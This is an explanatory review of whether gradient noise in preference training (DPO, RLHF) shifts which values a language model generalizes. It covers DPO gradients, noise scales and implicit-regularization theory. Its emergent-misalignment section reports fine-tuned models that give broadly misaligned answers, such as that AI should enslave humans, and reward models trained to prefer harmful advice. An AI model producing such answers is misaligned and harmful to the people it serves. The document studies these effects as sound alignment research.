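# Does gradient noise during preference training change which values generalize?

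## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

Preference training is one of the last stages in turning a large language model into an assistant. By then, the model has learned to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and usually also to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In preference training, raters, who may be people or other AI models, compare two responses to a prompt and pick the one they prefer. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it more likely to produce the kind of response the raters picked.

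Developers hope that whatever lay behind the raters' choices will carry over to conversations the raters never saw. Whether it does depends on the data, the starting model and perhaps the training algorithm. Each change to the weights is based on a small random sample of the comparisons, so it is slightly wrong. Researchers call this error gradient noise. It may be harmless, or it may tilt the model consistently across training runs towards one interpretation of the raters' choices over another.

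### From comparisons to a trained model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of them marked as preferred. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such data, in which a student wants help replying to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other suggests saying "you were busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it.

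To learn from pairs, an algorithm needs some account of how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 4 gives it a 98% chance.

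The older way of using this formula has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with its output layer changed to produce a single number. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the other. Developers then train the language model with reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discourages large changes in the model's response probabilities. It equals a constant β times the KL divergence, which measures how far those probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the same model before preference training.

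Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. For any given reward, the best model under the penalty has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales. One can turn that equation round and write the reward in terms of the model:

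r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π is the model in training and π₀ the reference model. Both responses in a pair share the same prompt, so the extra term cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

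The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the other one. Only the relative change counts, so the loss can fall while both responses become less likely.

### Where the noise comes in

The gradient measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Computing it over all the data at every step would be very slow, so the algorithm draws a batch of pairs, averages their gradients and moves the weights a step in the direction that reduces the batch's loss. The batch size is the number of pairs, and the learning rate scales the step. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

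*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) shows that the batch gradient equals the true gradient on average, with a variance inversely proportional to the batch size. Going from 16 pairs to 64 cuts the variance to a quarter and the typical error to a half. A longer step carries more of that error into the weights, so for plain SGD the noise level depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. This ratio is only a rough guide for AdamW, which rescales the step separately for each weight and which Zeng and colleagues describe as the default optimizer for language models. How large the error is for DPO depends on how its gradient weights the pairs.

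Preference training can take few updates. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 preference pairs in one pass, with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.00001, which takes about 63 updates. With a batch size of 64, the same pass would take 16 updates. Changing the batch size therefore alters both the noise and the amount of training, which causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

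### What it means for a value to generalize

Here, a model's "values" are the rules that describe what it does in new cases where several rules fit the training pairs equally well but disagree. The term need not imply an inner commitment. Researchers already measure values in this way. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers what game-like agents value from their choices on kinds of inputs absent from the training data. Its scores correctly predicted the direction of about 90% of held-out comparisons, so the choices were at least coherent enough to score. For language models, *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) uses requests that put two values in tension, such as honesty and helpfulness.

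Suppose in every training pair the raters preferred an answer that was both honest and polite to one that was neither. Let a model's reward be h points for honesty plus p points for politeness. The preferred answer then always leads by h + p, and the training loss depends only on that sum. After training, a user shows the model a business plan with a fatal flaw, and the model must choose between a blunt answer that names the flaw and a polite answer that hides it. Here the honest answer leads by h − p.

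| Rule learned | h | p | Loss on each training pair | Chance of choosing the blunt, honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty only | 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 98% |
| Politeness only | 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 2% |
| Both equally | 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 50% |

The training loss cannot distinguish these models, a problem machine-learning researchers call underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper documents cases, from medical imaging to language processing, in which such predictors behaved very differently once deployed.

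Gradient noise cannot change the outcome in the toy example, because every pair pushes h and p by the same amount. The gap between them stays what it was before training, whichever pairs are in the batch. Noise can matter only if the pairs differ in how strongly they bear on honesty and on politeness, or if the network combines the two in a less simple way. Both are surely true of real data and real networks. But the toy example does show that the starting point alone can determine which value generalizes.

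An experiment with supervised fine-tuning found much the same in real models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic documents that explained a set of cheese preferences. The documents for the first copy explained them by a liking for affordable things, and those for the second by a liking for American things. Both copies then went through identical fine-tuning on the cheese preferences. Afterwards the first favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on politics. If earlier training can determine this firmly which value generalizes, gradient noise may have little effect.

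Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) come closest to the honest-and-polite test in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They showed nine language models a user's past choices, in which a value such as avoiding harm always coincided with a surface feature such as formal language, and then offered choices that separated the value from the feature. The models followed the value only 30% of the time. The examples were in the prompt and no weights changed, so the result is not direct evidence about gradient noise. But the design would be fairly easy to adapt to DPO, and the 30% rate is a hint that politeness may start with an advantage over honesty.

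### The causal chain, and two claims that are easy to confuse

For noise to change which values generalize, the noise level must affect which solution (setting of the weights) training reaches, and those solutions must behave differently out of distribution. High-noise and low-noise runs might instead reach the same solution, or different weights that compute the same outputs, as when two neurons swap positions. Learning rate and batch size also affect how far training gets, so a fair test needs a matched-loss comparison, which compares runs with different settings that reached the same training loss.

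"Noise changes the values" could still mean two things. Suppose twenty low-noise runs differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the order of the data and other chance events. On the business-plan test, the resulting models choose honesty 70% of the time on average, and nearly all are within a few points of that. If twenty high-noise runs averaged 55%, that would be a systematic shift toward one rule. If they still averaged 70% but ranged from 45% to 95%, that would be a larger seed spread, meaning that noise makes the outcome less predictable without favouring either rule. A developer could use a systematic shift to steer a model, but could only deal with seed spread by training several models and checking each one.

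*Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) proves that noise can spread out the results of training runs without shifting their average. If the loss is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in all directions, the weights averaged over many runs follow the noiseless path exactly, whatever the noise level. Noise adds only scatter, which raises the expected loss. A neural network's loss is not quadratic, however, and average behaviour can change even when the average weights don't. For example, if a model gives harmful answers 0% of the time at low noise, scatter can only raise that rate in some runs, because no run can fall below zero. The average then rises even though the noise favoured no direction. A study therefore has to report the whole distribution of runs, because comparing one run at each noise level is close to worthless.

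### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow domain. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

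Emergent misalignment suits this question well because the training data fit both a narrow rule (write insecure code) and a broad one (be harmful), and the model's answers to ordinary questions show which it learned. The effect is also large enough to measure. However, most of the work uses supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates single answers and never sees a rejected one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, using graders that rewarded incorrect answers, but that still differs from learning from preference pairs.

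Puri and Prakash did use preference pairs. They marked harmful medical or financial advice as the preferred response and trained several kinds of model on the same 1,000 pairs. Before training, a Llama-based reward model never scored the harmful response higher; afterward, it did so in 86.0–97.3% of pairs from domains outside its training. Language models trained with supervised fine-tuning gave misaligned answers to 1.2–8% of open questions, while those trained with DPO gave none in 800 answers. Yet DPO did change the Llama model, which assigned the harmful response a higher likelihood than the sound one in 66.8–71.2% of test pairs, up from 24.8%. The study compared training objectives, not noise levels, but its DPO results matter for studying noise. A count of misaligned answers that is already zero cannot fall and may miss small rises, so likelihoods would be the better measure.

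### Three answers in circulation

Many machine-learning researchers would expect noise to matter because it selects flatter solutions, ones where the loss rises slowly as the weights change. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, repeat the classic argument that noise keeps training out of narrow valleys in the loss, and that solutions in wide valleys should generalize better. This is a form of implicit regularization, a preference for some solutions that comes from the algorithm rather than the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) supports this with theory, showing on a specially constructed dataset that training on one example at a time can end with a fundamentally different bias from training on all the data at once. If this answer holds for preference training,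 average behaviour should differ between noise levels even at matched loss. But Pascanu and colleagues note a dispute over whether "flat" is well enough defined, and complain that such research has focused too much on generalization within the training domain. Even if noise does lead to a different, flatter solution, the resulting model could be no more honest.

Vyas and colleagues defend a second view, that noise hardly matters when training sees each example only once. They trained image classifiers and a small GPT-2 language model from scratch at several batch sizes. Small batches often reached a better loss with repeated passes over limited data, but this advantage vanished in a single pass. When they enlarged the batch partway through a noisy run, its loss soon dropped and then tracked the curve of a run that had low noise from the start, shifted in time. They call this the "golden path",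 as opposed to a "fork in the road", because noise disturbs training without changing the path it follows. The idea is attractive here because preference training often makes only one or a few passes. If it holds, high noise should increase the spread across seeds but cause little systematic shift. However, their experiments differ greatly from a single pass over 1,000 pairs with a pretrained model, and two models can agree closely on familiar inputs while differing on the rare ones where honesty and politeness conflict.

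On the third view, learning rate and batch size change behaviour only by changing how far training goes. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment mostly grew as the training loss fell. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for runs that were better aligned than others at an equal or lower loss. The differences were small, and shrank as they used more evaluation questions. If this holds generally, the settings should have no effect when runs are compared at the same loss. But these were supervised runs with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen, and the schedules changed step size and noise together. Zhang and colleagues also leave open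 whether their runs all reached the same solution or different, equally misaligned ones.

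## Where does the noise in a preference gradient come from, and how large is it?

A batch gradient is noisy because each preference pair has a gradient with its own direction and size, so the average depends on which pairs happen to be in the batch. For DPO, one can derive both the direction and the size from the loss.

### The push from a single pair

Let z be the scaled margin, the expression inside σ in the DPO loss. It is positive if training has made the preferred response more likely relative to the other one. The pair's loss is −log σ(z), which changes at a rate of −σ(−z) as z grows. The reference model π₀ stays fixed, so only the two π terms in z respond to a change in the weights. Multiplying the rates of change gives

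gradient = −β σ(−z) [ ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x) ]

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. Moving the weights along the bracket makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The number σ(−z) lies between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the push. Papers usually call it a weight, but "multiplier" avoids confusion with the weights of the network.

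Before the first update, π and π₀ are the same model, so z is 0 and every pair has a multiplier of ½, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives. After that, the multipliers differ from pair to pair. A pair at z = 4 has a multiplier of 0.02, while a pair the model still ranks wrongly, at z = −1, has one of 0.73. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without the multiplier could make the language model degenerate.

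The noise therefore depends on which pairs the model has yet to fit. Suppose 90% of the pairs have reached z = 4 and the other 10% are stuck at z = −1. The stuck pairs supply 82% of the total multiplier. A batch of 16 contains 1.6 of them on average, but nearly one batch in five contains none and produces almost no gradient. If honesty and politeness conflict in the stuck pairs, random sampling determines when the model trains on that conflict.

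In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the average length of the batch gradient in an ordinary DPO run rose from about 30 in the first 83 steps to about 90 in the rest, even though falling multipliers would, on their own, shrink it. Their other measurements imply that the typical multiplier fell only to about 0.39, so the brackets must have grown or become better aligned with one another. The length alone does not show how much of the increase was noise.

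The size of the noise also depends on the constant β. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at several values of β and found that the initial gradient was proportional to β, to within about 2% over a 20-fold range. Under plain SGD, doubling β therefore doubles the early steps and the noise in them, as doubling the learning rate would. Researchers who vary β to keep a model closer to its reference also change the noise level.

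### Where the randomness enters

In DPO most of the noise comes from the choice of pairs. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, split its variance into two parts. Write w for a pair's multiplier and g for its bracket. Leaving out β and the batch size,

variance ≈ E[w]² Var[g] + E[‖g‖²] Var[w]

where E is the average over pairs and Var[g] adds up the variance over all the network's weights. The part with Var[g] comes from pairs that push in different directions, and the part with Var[w] from pairs that push with different strengths. At the first step every w is ½, so all the noise is in the directions. The split is exact if w and g are independent. They probably aren't, since a pair with a large g tends to change its own margin faster.

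The paper tests this idea with one pass of DPO over UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, grouping the pairs by prompt complexity and by the gap in quality between the responses. The variance of the gradient's length was 5.4 times as large in the noisiest group as in the quietest, and it roughly tripled from simple to complex prompts. The effect of the quality gap is harder to interpret. The paper argues that pairs of similar quality have margins near zero, which makes w swing between 0 and 1, but a margin near zero puts w near ½. The published table also shows variance rising with distinguishability, which contradicts the argument unless "high" in that table means "hard to distinguish".

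A prompt can be noisy and still teach the model little. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample pairs of responses to a prompt from the model, compute the probability that the model's implicit reward favours one over the other, and take the variance of that probability. They prove that

length of the prompt's average gradient ≤ C × (preference variance)^(1/3)

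where C grows with β, the length of the responses and the model's sensitivity to its weights. This limits the signal, not the noise, because the individual pairs may push hard in directions that cancel. The bound also can't describe ordinary DPO at the first step. All implicit rewards are then zero, and so is the preference variance, yet Kruzhilov measured gradients that were not zero. A second version avoids this by computing the variance with an external reward model and adding terms for the mismatch. It was useful in practice: training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance beat training on all of them.

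Raters add a different kind of randomness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 1 point higher than another still loses 27% of their comparisons, and each such label reverses the sign of the bracketed term. Larger batches average out the randomness from choosing pairs, but the labels are fixed once they are in the dataset, so even a batch of the entire dataset contains every misleading one.

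Reinforcement learning also has to sample its responses, so the same prompt yields new responses, new rewards and a new gradient each time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts this with DPO, whose gradient on a given pair is exact. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a basic estimator with rewards between 0 and 1, the upper bound on the variance grows in proportion to the number of actions, which are tokens for a language model. Two common algorithms handle this variance differently. GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, which usually lowers the variance but lets the critic's errors bias the gradient.

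In simulations of a running robot, Wei and colleagues found that PPO's gradient had less noise relative to its signal than GRPO's in 66 of 90 comparisons. But in all 90, PPO's average gradient pointed further from the true one than GRPO's. If training a language model with PPO and GRPO produced different values, noise would be only one possible cause.

Diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked words rather than going from left to right, have another source of noise. Calculating their exact response probabilities takes too much computation, so training uses estimates from random maskings, and the same preference pair gives a different gradient each time. Variance-reduced preference optimization aims to reduce this error. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, adds some noise to any of these methods.

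### How large is the error in one batch?

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the gradients of single pairs. McCandlish and colleagues give the covariance of the batch gradient as Σ/B for a batch of B independently drawn pairs. Training usually goes through a shuffled dataset without repeating a pair, which changes the factor 1/B to roughly 1/B − 1/D for a dataset of D pairs. With 9,000 pairs and a batch size of 32, this reduces the covariance by under half a percent. The more important consequence for short runs is that the errors of all the batches in one complete pass would cancel exactly if the weights stayed fixed. In a single pass of DPO, shuffling can therefore affect the result only because the weights change between batches.

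To compare noise with signal, McCandlish and colleagues use the simple noise scale:

simple noise scale = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖²

Here tr(Σ) is the total variance over all weights and G is the true gradient. Dividing the noise scale by the batch size B gives the batch gradient's expected squared error relative to the squared length of G. From this ratio, Wei and colleagues derive a cosine of about 1/√(1 + noise scale/B) between the batch gradient and the true gradient, for an unbiased estimator. When the batch size equals the noise scale, the cosine is 0.71. At a sixteenth of that batch size, it is 0.24, so the update is mostly noise.

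We can measure the noise scale using two batch sizes, because the expected squared length of a batch gradient is ‖G‖² + tr(Σ)/B. Suppose the expected squared length is 5 for batches of 8 pairs and 2 for batches of 32. Solving the two equations gives ‖G‖² = 1 and tr(Σ) = 32, so the noise scale, tr(Σ)/‖G‖², is 32 pairs.

Despite how cheap this is, nobody appears to have published a simple noise scale for DPO. The nearest recent measurements come from other kinds of training:

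- **Supervised fine-tuning.** *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) estimated the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on sentiment classification, along one direction in weight space. Noise equalled signal at a batch size of about 128 to 256.
- **Reinforcement learning on simulated control tasks.** Wei and colleagues measured noise scales for GRPO from 13 attempts, for a pendulum over 5 actions, to 4,032, for the running robot over 200 actions. The networks were tiny compared with language models.
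- **Reinforcement learning on mathematics.** Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. Between 512 and 8,192 responses per update, the gradient's length fell almost with the square root of the batch size, as it should if noise dominates. Going from 16,384 to 32,768 responses cut it to 0.82 of its previous length, where pure noise would have given 0.71.

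Putting 0.82, from the last of these results, into the formula for the squared length gives a rough noise scale of about 30,000 responses. At that noise scale, the length should fall as the batch size to the power −0.46 between 512 and 8,192 responses, and Li, Wang and colleagues measured −0.47. The estimate compares separate runs with different learning rates, so it could easily be off by a factor of two or more, but typical batches in that experiment were clearly far below the noise scale. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) also found far more noise than signal in GRPO on mathematics, using gradients of the model's output scores across eight responses to each prompt.

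If DPO resembled the sentiment task, an update on 32 pairs would have a cosine similarity of only 0.33 to 0.45 with the true gradient. That is a guess, and noise scales do not transfer well. They can change even within a run. When McCandlish and colleagues cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size 16-fold partway through training, the noise scale rose about 16-fold, then returned to roughly its old value once they restored the settings. The noise scale also does not always predict the best batch size. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, a 2025 paper on another family of reinforcement learning methods, reports little correlation between the two.

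The simple noise scale is also a limited guide to which values generalize, because it adds up the noise over all weights. The relevant noise is the part that shifts the model's tradeoff between honesty and politeness, which could be large or small without changing the total much.

### From a noisy gradient to noisy weights

In plain SGD with learning rate η, batch size B and per-example gradient covariance Σ, each step adds an error with covariance η²Σ/B to the weights. Over T/η steps, the learning rates sum to T and, if the errors are independent, their covariances sum to TηΣ/B. For a fixed T, the noise therefore depends on η/B, which *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) calls the temperature. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use η(N/B − 1) for N training examples, which is N times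 this ratio, corrected for sampling without replacement.

Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021) show in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* that this rule fails at large learning rates and at small batch sizes. They also restate that Σ vanishes if a model reaches zero loss on every example. DPO's loss is positive at any finite margin, but its noise should shrink as the multipliers approach zero. Contradictory labels prevent this, because no model can fit the same pair in both directions.

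The batch size in these formulas can be larger than the number of pairs a GPU processes at once. With gradient accumulation, the GPU processes several micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. Eight micro-batches of four pairs give the same DPO gradient as one batch of 32, apart from dropout and rounding. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore treat accumulation as an implementation detail that doesn't affect learning.

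Adam and its variant AdamW change the picture because they divide each weight's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. Suppose the gradient for one weight averages μ and varies by s from pair to pair. Its error in a batch is then about s/√B. If that is much larger than μ, Adam divides by roughly s/√B, and the step becomes approximately

η ( μ√B / s + a random number of size about 1 )

The noise in each step is now about equal to the learning rate η, whatever the batch size B, while a larger batch strengthens the signal. A larger batch also means fewer steps over a fixed number of pairs. The total signal and total noise over those steps are both proportional to η/√B, so raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size keeps both constant.

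Li, Wang and colleagues tested this square-root rule in their mathematics experiment. The learning curves nearly coincided for batches of 512 to 8,192 responses and separated for larger ones. When they doubled the batch size without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more responses to reach the same score. Adam's division also cancels constant factors in the gradient, so, as Kruzhilov notes, AdamW partly hides the effect of β.

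### A published DPO run at two batch sizes

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and LoRA on up to 9,000 preference pairs about helpfulness or harmlessness. Each update used a batch of 32 pairs, accumulated from 8 micro-batches of 4, so one pass over 9,000 pairs took about 281 updates.

Their measurements give an indirect hint that noise caused much of the weights' movement. After training on one goal, they trained on a second and recorded how far the LoRA matrices moved, relative to the matrices' size. The distance was about 5% in runs of 58 and 69 updates, 9% in runs of about 281, and 16% in runs of 875. If every update were the same size, the distance would have grown 15-fold from the shortest run to the longest for movement in a constant direction, and 3.9-fold for a random walk. It grew about 3.5-fold,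 which is close to the random walk. However, the runs used different data, and the movement would also have slowed if the signal weakened or changed direction as the model fit its preference pairs.

Now suppose someone repeats the run on 9,000 pairs with other batch sizes, keeping one pass and the same learning rate. Under plain SGD, the settings compare as follows, with the run at batch size 32 as the unit:

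| Batch size | Updates | Typical error per gradient | Noise level (η/B) | Total learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,125 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 32 | 281 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 128 | 70 | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |

The last two columns are identical because one pass over D pairs takes D/B updates, which makes the total learning rate ηD/B, or D times the noise level. A model trained with batch size 8 has noisier gradients but also four times the total learning rate, so either could explain a difference in its values.

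Adjusting the learning rate does not separate the effect of noise from the effect of the amount of training. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter when the batch size drops from 32 to 8 equalizes the amount of training, but it also equalizes the noise level, so the two runs no longer differ in noise. Adam has the same problem when noise dominates, because signal and noise both scale with η/√B. At an unchanged learning rate, reducing the batch size from 32 to 8 roughly doubles both.

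This makes practical advice about batch size hard to interpret. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 32 to 128 pairs for DPO and warns that with fewer, noise makes the model swing between helpfulness and safety. That would be a direct effect of noise on values, but the guide's only support is a general appeal to "empirical evidence across DPO implementations". Bhandari and colleagues trained at batch size 8 on UltraFeedback without this problem. After one pass on instruction-following, the model had shifted towards the preferred response in 85% of instruction-following pairs and 84% of honesty pairs. Those two goals are compatible, though, so the result is weak evidence about goals that conflict.

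Separating the effect of noise from that of the amount of training requires changing something besides η and B. Four passes at batch size 32 take 1,125 updates, as many as one pass at batch size 8, so the total learning rate is the same while the noise level is a quarter as large. But the model then sees every pair four times and may memorize some of them. Using new pairs throughout would avoid the repetition but would require 36,000 pairs instead of 9,000. Li, Wang and colleagues reject comparisons at equal numbers of updates because the run with larger batches has learned from more data.

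## How could noise choose between solutions that fit the data equally well?

Gradient noise averages to zero at any fixed setting of the weights, but it doesn't quite cancel out over a run, because each error moves the weights and the next gradient is computed at the new position. If the loss curves differently there, errors in opposite directions no longer cancel, which leaves a small net push on the weights.

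A model with only two weights, u and v, is enough to show where that push can lead. Its output is the product uv and the target is 1, so the loss is ½(uv − 1)². Every point on the curve uv = 1 fits perfectly, including u = v = 1 and u = 2, v = ½. These solutions form the floor of a valley in the loss. The valley is narrower in some places than in others, and the curvature across it is

h = u² + v²

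The loss is constant along the floor, so h measures the sharpness of a solution. Its lowest possible value is 2, at u = v = 1. At u = 2, v = ½, h is 4.25, and a small change in v changes the output twice as much as it does at u = v = 1. The flattest solutions in this model are therefore balanced, meaning that their two weights have equal size.

Three results describe how plain SGD could end up in one part of such a valley rather than another. The evidence for them comes from mathematics and supervised experiments, mostly on image classifiers, and none of it involves preference training.

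### A hidden penalty on batch gradients

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out where a run ends up on average after one pass over shuffled data. Their argument is easiest to follow for a pass of two batches, with gradients a and b at the starting weights. The first step moves the weights by −ηa. By then the second batch's gradient has changed from b to about b − ηH_b a, where H_b is the Hessian of that batch's loss, the matrix that describes how its gradient changes as the weights move. The two steps together move the weights by

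−η(a + b) + η² H_b a

In the opposite order, the last term is η² H_a b. The first term is the same in both orders, so batch order affects only the much smaller η² term. Averaged over the two orders, that term is (η²/2)(H_b a + H_a b).

Part of that average has nothing to do with noise. A run that took infinitely small steps down the full loss would also bend as it went, which produces an η² term of its own. After subtracting it, Smith and colleagues' calculation leaves a push of

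−(η²/4) ∇( ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² )

This push leads downhill on the squared lengths of the batch gradients. The average run therefore behaves as if it were descending smoothly on a modified loss, the original loss L plus η/4 times the average squared length of a batch gradient. For batches much smaller than the dataset, one can split the penalty in two:

modified loss ≈ L + (η/4) ‖G‖² + (η/4B) tr(Σ)

G is the true gradient and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the single-example gradients. Only the last term depends on the batch size, and it is proportional to the noise level, η/B. The formula describes the average over runs, so it predicts a systematic shift in the weights, in addition to any variation between random seeds.

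To test this, Smith and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They used a very small learning rate, which makes the hidden penalty weak, and added the same penalty to the loss explicitly. This raised test accuracy. The best strength for the added penalty was 1/64, which was also the best learning rate without the added penalty, as the theory predicts.

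They also took 16 small steps on each batch instead of one long step. To first order, this adds the same noise to the weights but makes the hidden penalty a sixteenth as strong. With each method at its best learning rate, accuracy was 88.8% for 16 steps and 93.5% for one. For this model and dataset at least, the benefit seems to come from the penalty's average push on the weights, not from random scatter.

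The derivation assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches in a pass is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. The penalty also cannot rank solutions that fit every example perfectly, because every single-example gradient is zero at those solutions, which makes the penalty zero too. It can only influence the path training takes to one of them. DPO differs because the gradients of its pairs never quite reach zero.

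Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, also object that the modified loss is accurate only for a limited time, while the solution SGD settles at depends on its long-run behaviour. They favour an explanation based on stability.

### Some solutions are too sharp to stay at

Suppose a model has one weight, at a distance θ from a solution where the loss has curvature h. A full-gradient step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. If h is above 2/η, each step overshoots the solution and lands farther away than it started, even though the loss at the solution is zero.

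SGD is harder to keep in place because the curvature differs from batch to batch. With independently drawn examples, the average of θ² changes in each step by a factor of

(1 − ηh)² + η² Var(h_i) / B

where h_i is the curvature for a single example. Take a learning rate of 0.1 and suppose half the examples have curvature 0 and the other half 30. The mean is 15, below the full-gradient limit of 20. With a batch size of 4, the factor is 0.81 and the weight settles. With a batch size of 1, it is 2.5, so a small disturbance grows until the weight has left the neighbourhood. The solution, the data and the learning rate are the same in both cases.

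Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, prove a version of this for models with many weights. SGD can remain near a zero-loss solution only if

‖H‖_F ≤ (1/η) √(B/μ)

Here ‖H‖_F, the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, is the square root of the sum of the squared curvatures. The number μ measures how strongly the noise concentrates in the steep directions and how strongly it grows with the loss. In the convolutional networks tested, μ was close to 1 and barely changed as network size increased over 100 times. Cutting the batch size from 32 to 8 halves the permitted sharpness, as does doubling the learning rate. The limit therefore depends on η/√B, so runs with the same η/B can have different limits.

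The proof considers the noise alone. Each step's noise multiplies the expected loss by at least μη²‖H‖_F²/B, and if that number is above 1, the loss grows exponentially. Wu and colleagues checked this by training networks with full gradients until the networks had nearly converged to a sharp solution, then switching to SGD at the same learning rate. Ten steps of SGD moved every small model they examined to a region of high loss. In larger image classifiers, the final sharpness was often close to the theoretical limit.

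Stability depends on more than sharpness. In the one-weight example, the unevenness of the examples made small batches unstable. In *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, Ma and Ying (2021) extend the analysis to such unevenness and find that SGD limits it too. A solution that is very sensitive to a handful of examples can be unstable even if its average curvature is moderate.

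However, stability only sets an upper limit on curvature. For a batch size of 1, Wu and Su prove that the sum of all curvatures must be at most 2/η. In the two-weight model with a learning rate of 0.05, this allows any h up to 40 and rules out only solutions where one weight is larger than about 6.3, so SGD could stay at u = 2, v = ½ forever. The theorems also assume square loss and a solution that fits every example exactly, and DPO has no such solution at finite weights.

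### Drifting along the valley floor

If the labels are noisy, SGD keeps moving even after it has found a stable solution. Suppose the target in the two-weight model is 1 + e, where e is random, averages zero and has variance s². The loss is then ½(uv − 1 − e)². A fixed dataset with contradictory labels can have the same effect. If half the labels are 0 and half are 2, a randomly drawn label equals 1 + e with s = 1.

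Let r be the residual uv − 1 − e, with e averaged over a batch, so that its variance is s²/B. The gradient is rv for the weight u and ru for the weight v. One step gives

u′ = u − ηrv and v′ = v − ηru

Squaring both and subtracting makes the two −2ηruv terms cancel, which leaves

u′² − v′² = (u² − v²)(1 − η²r²)

This is exact. Every step multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by 1 − (ηr)², and since r appears squared, positive and negative errors shrink it equally. That is why they don't cancel. Near the valley floor r² averages about s²/B, so the imbalance halves in about

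ln 2 × B / (η²s²) steps

With a learning rate of 0.05 and s = 1, that is about 280 steps at a batch size of 1 and 8,900 at a batch size of 32. Starting from u = 2, v = ½, the drift goes as follows:

| Imbalance u² − v² | u, v | Sharpness h | Steps at batch size 1 | Steps at batch size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 2.00, 0.50 | 4.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.88 | 1.52, 0.66 | 2.74 | 280 | 8,900 |
| 0.94 | 1.25, 0.80 | 2.21 | 550 | 17,700 |
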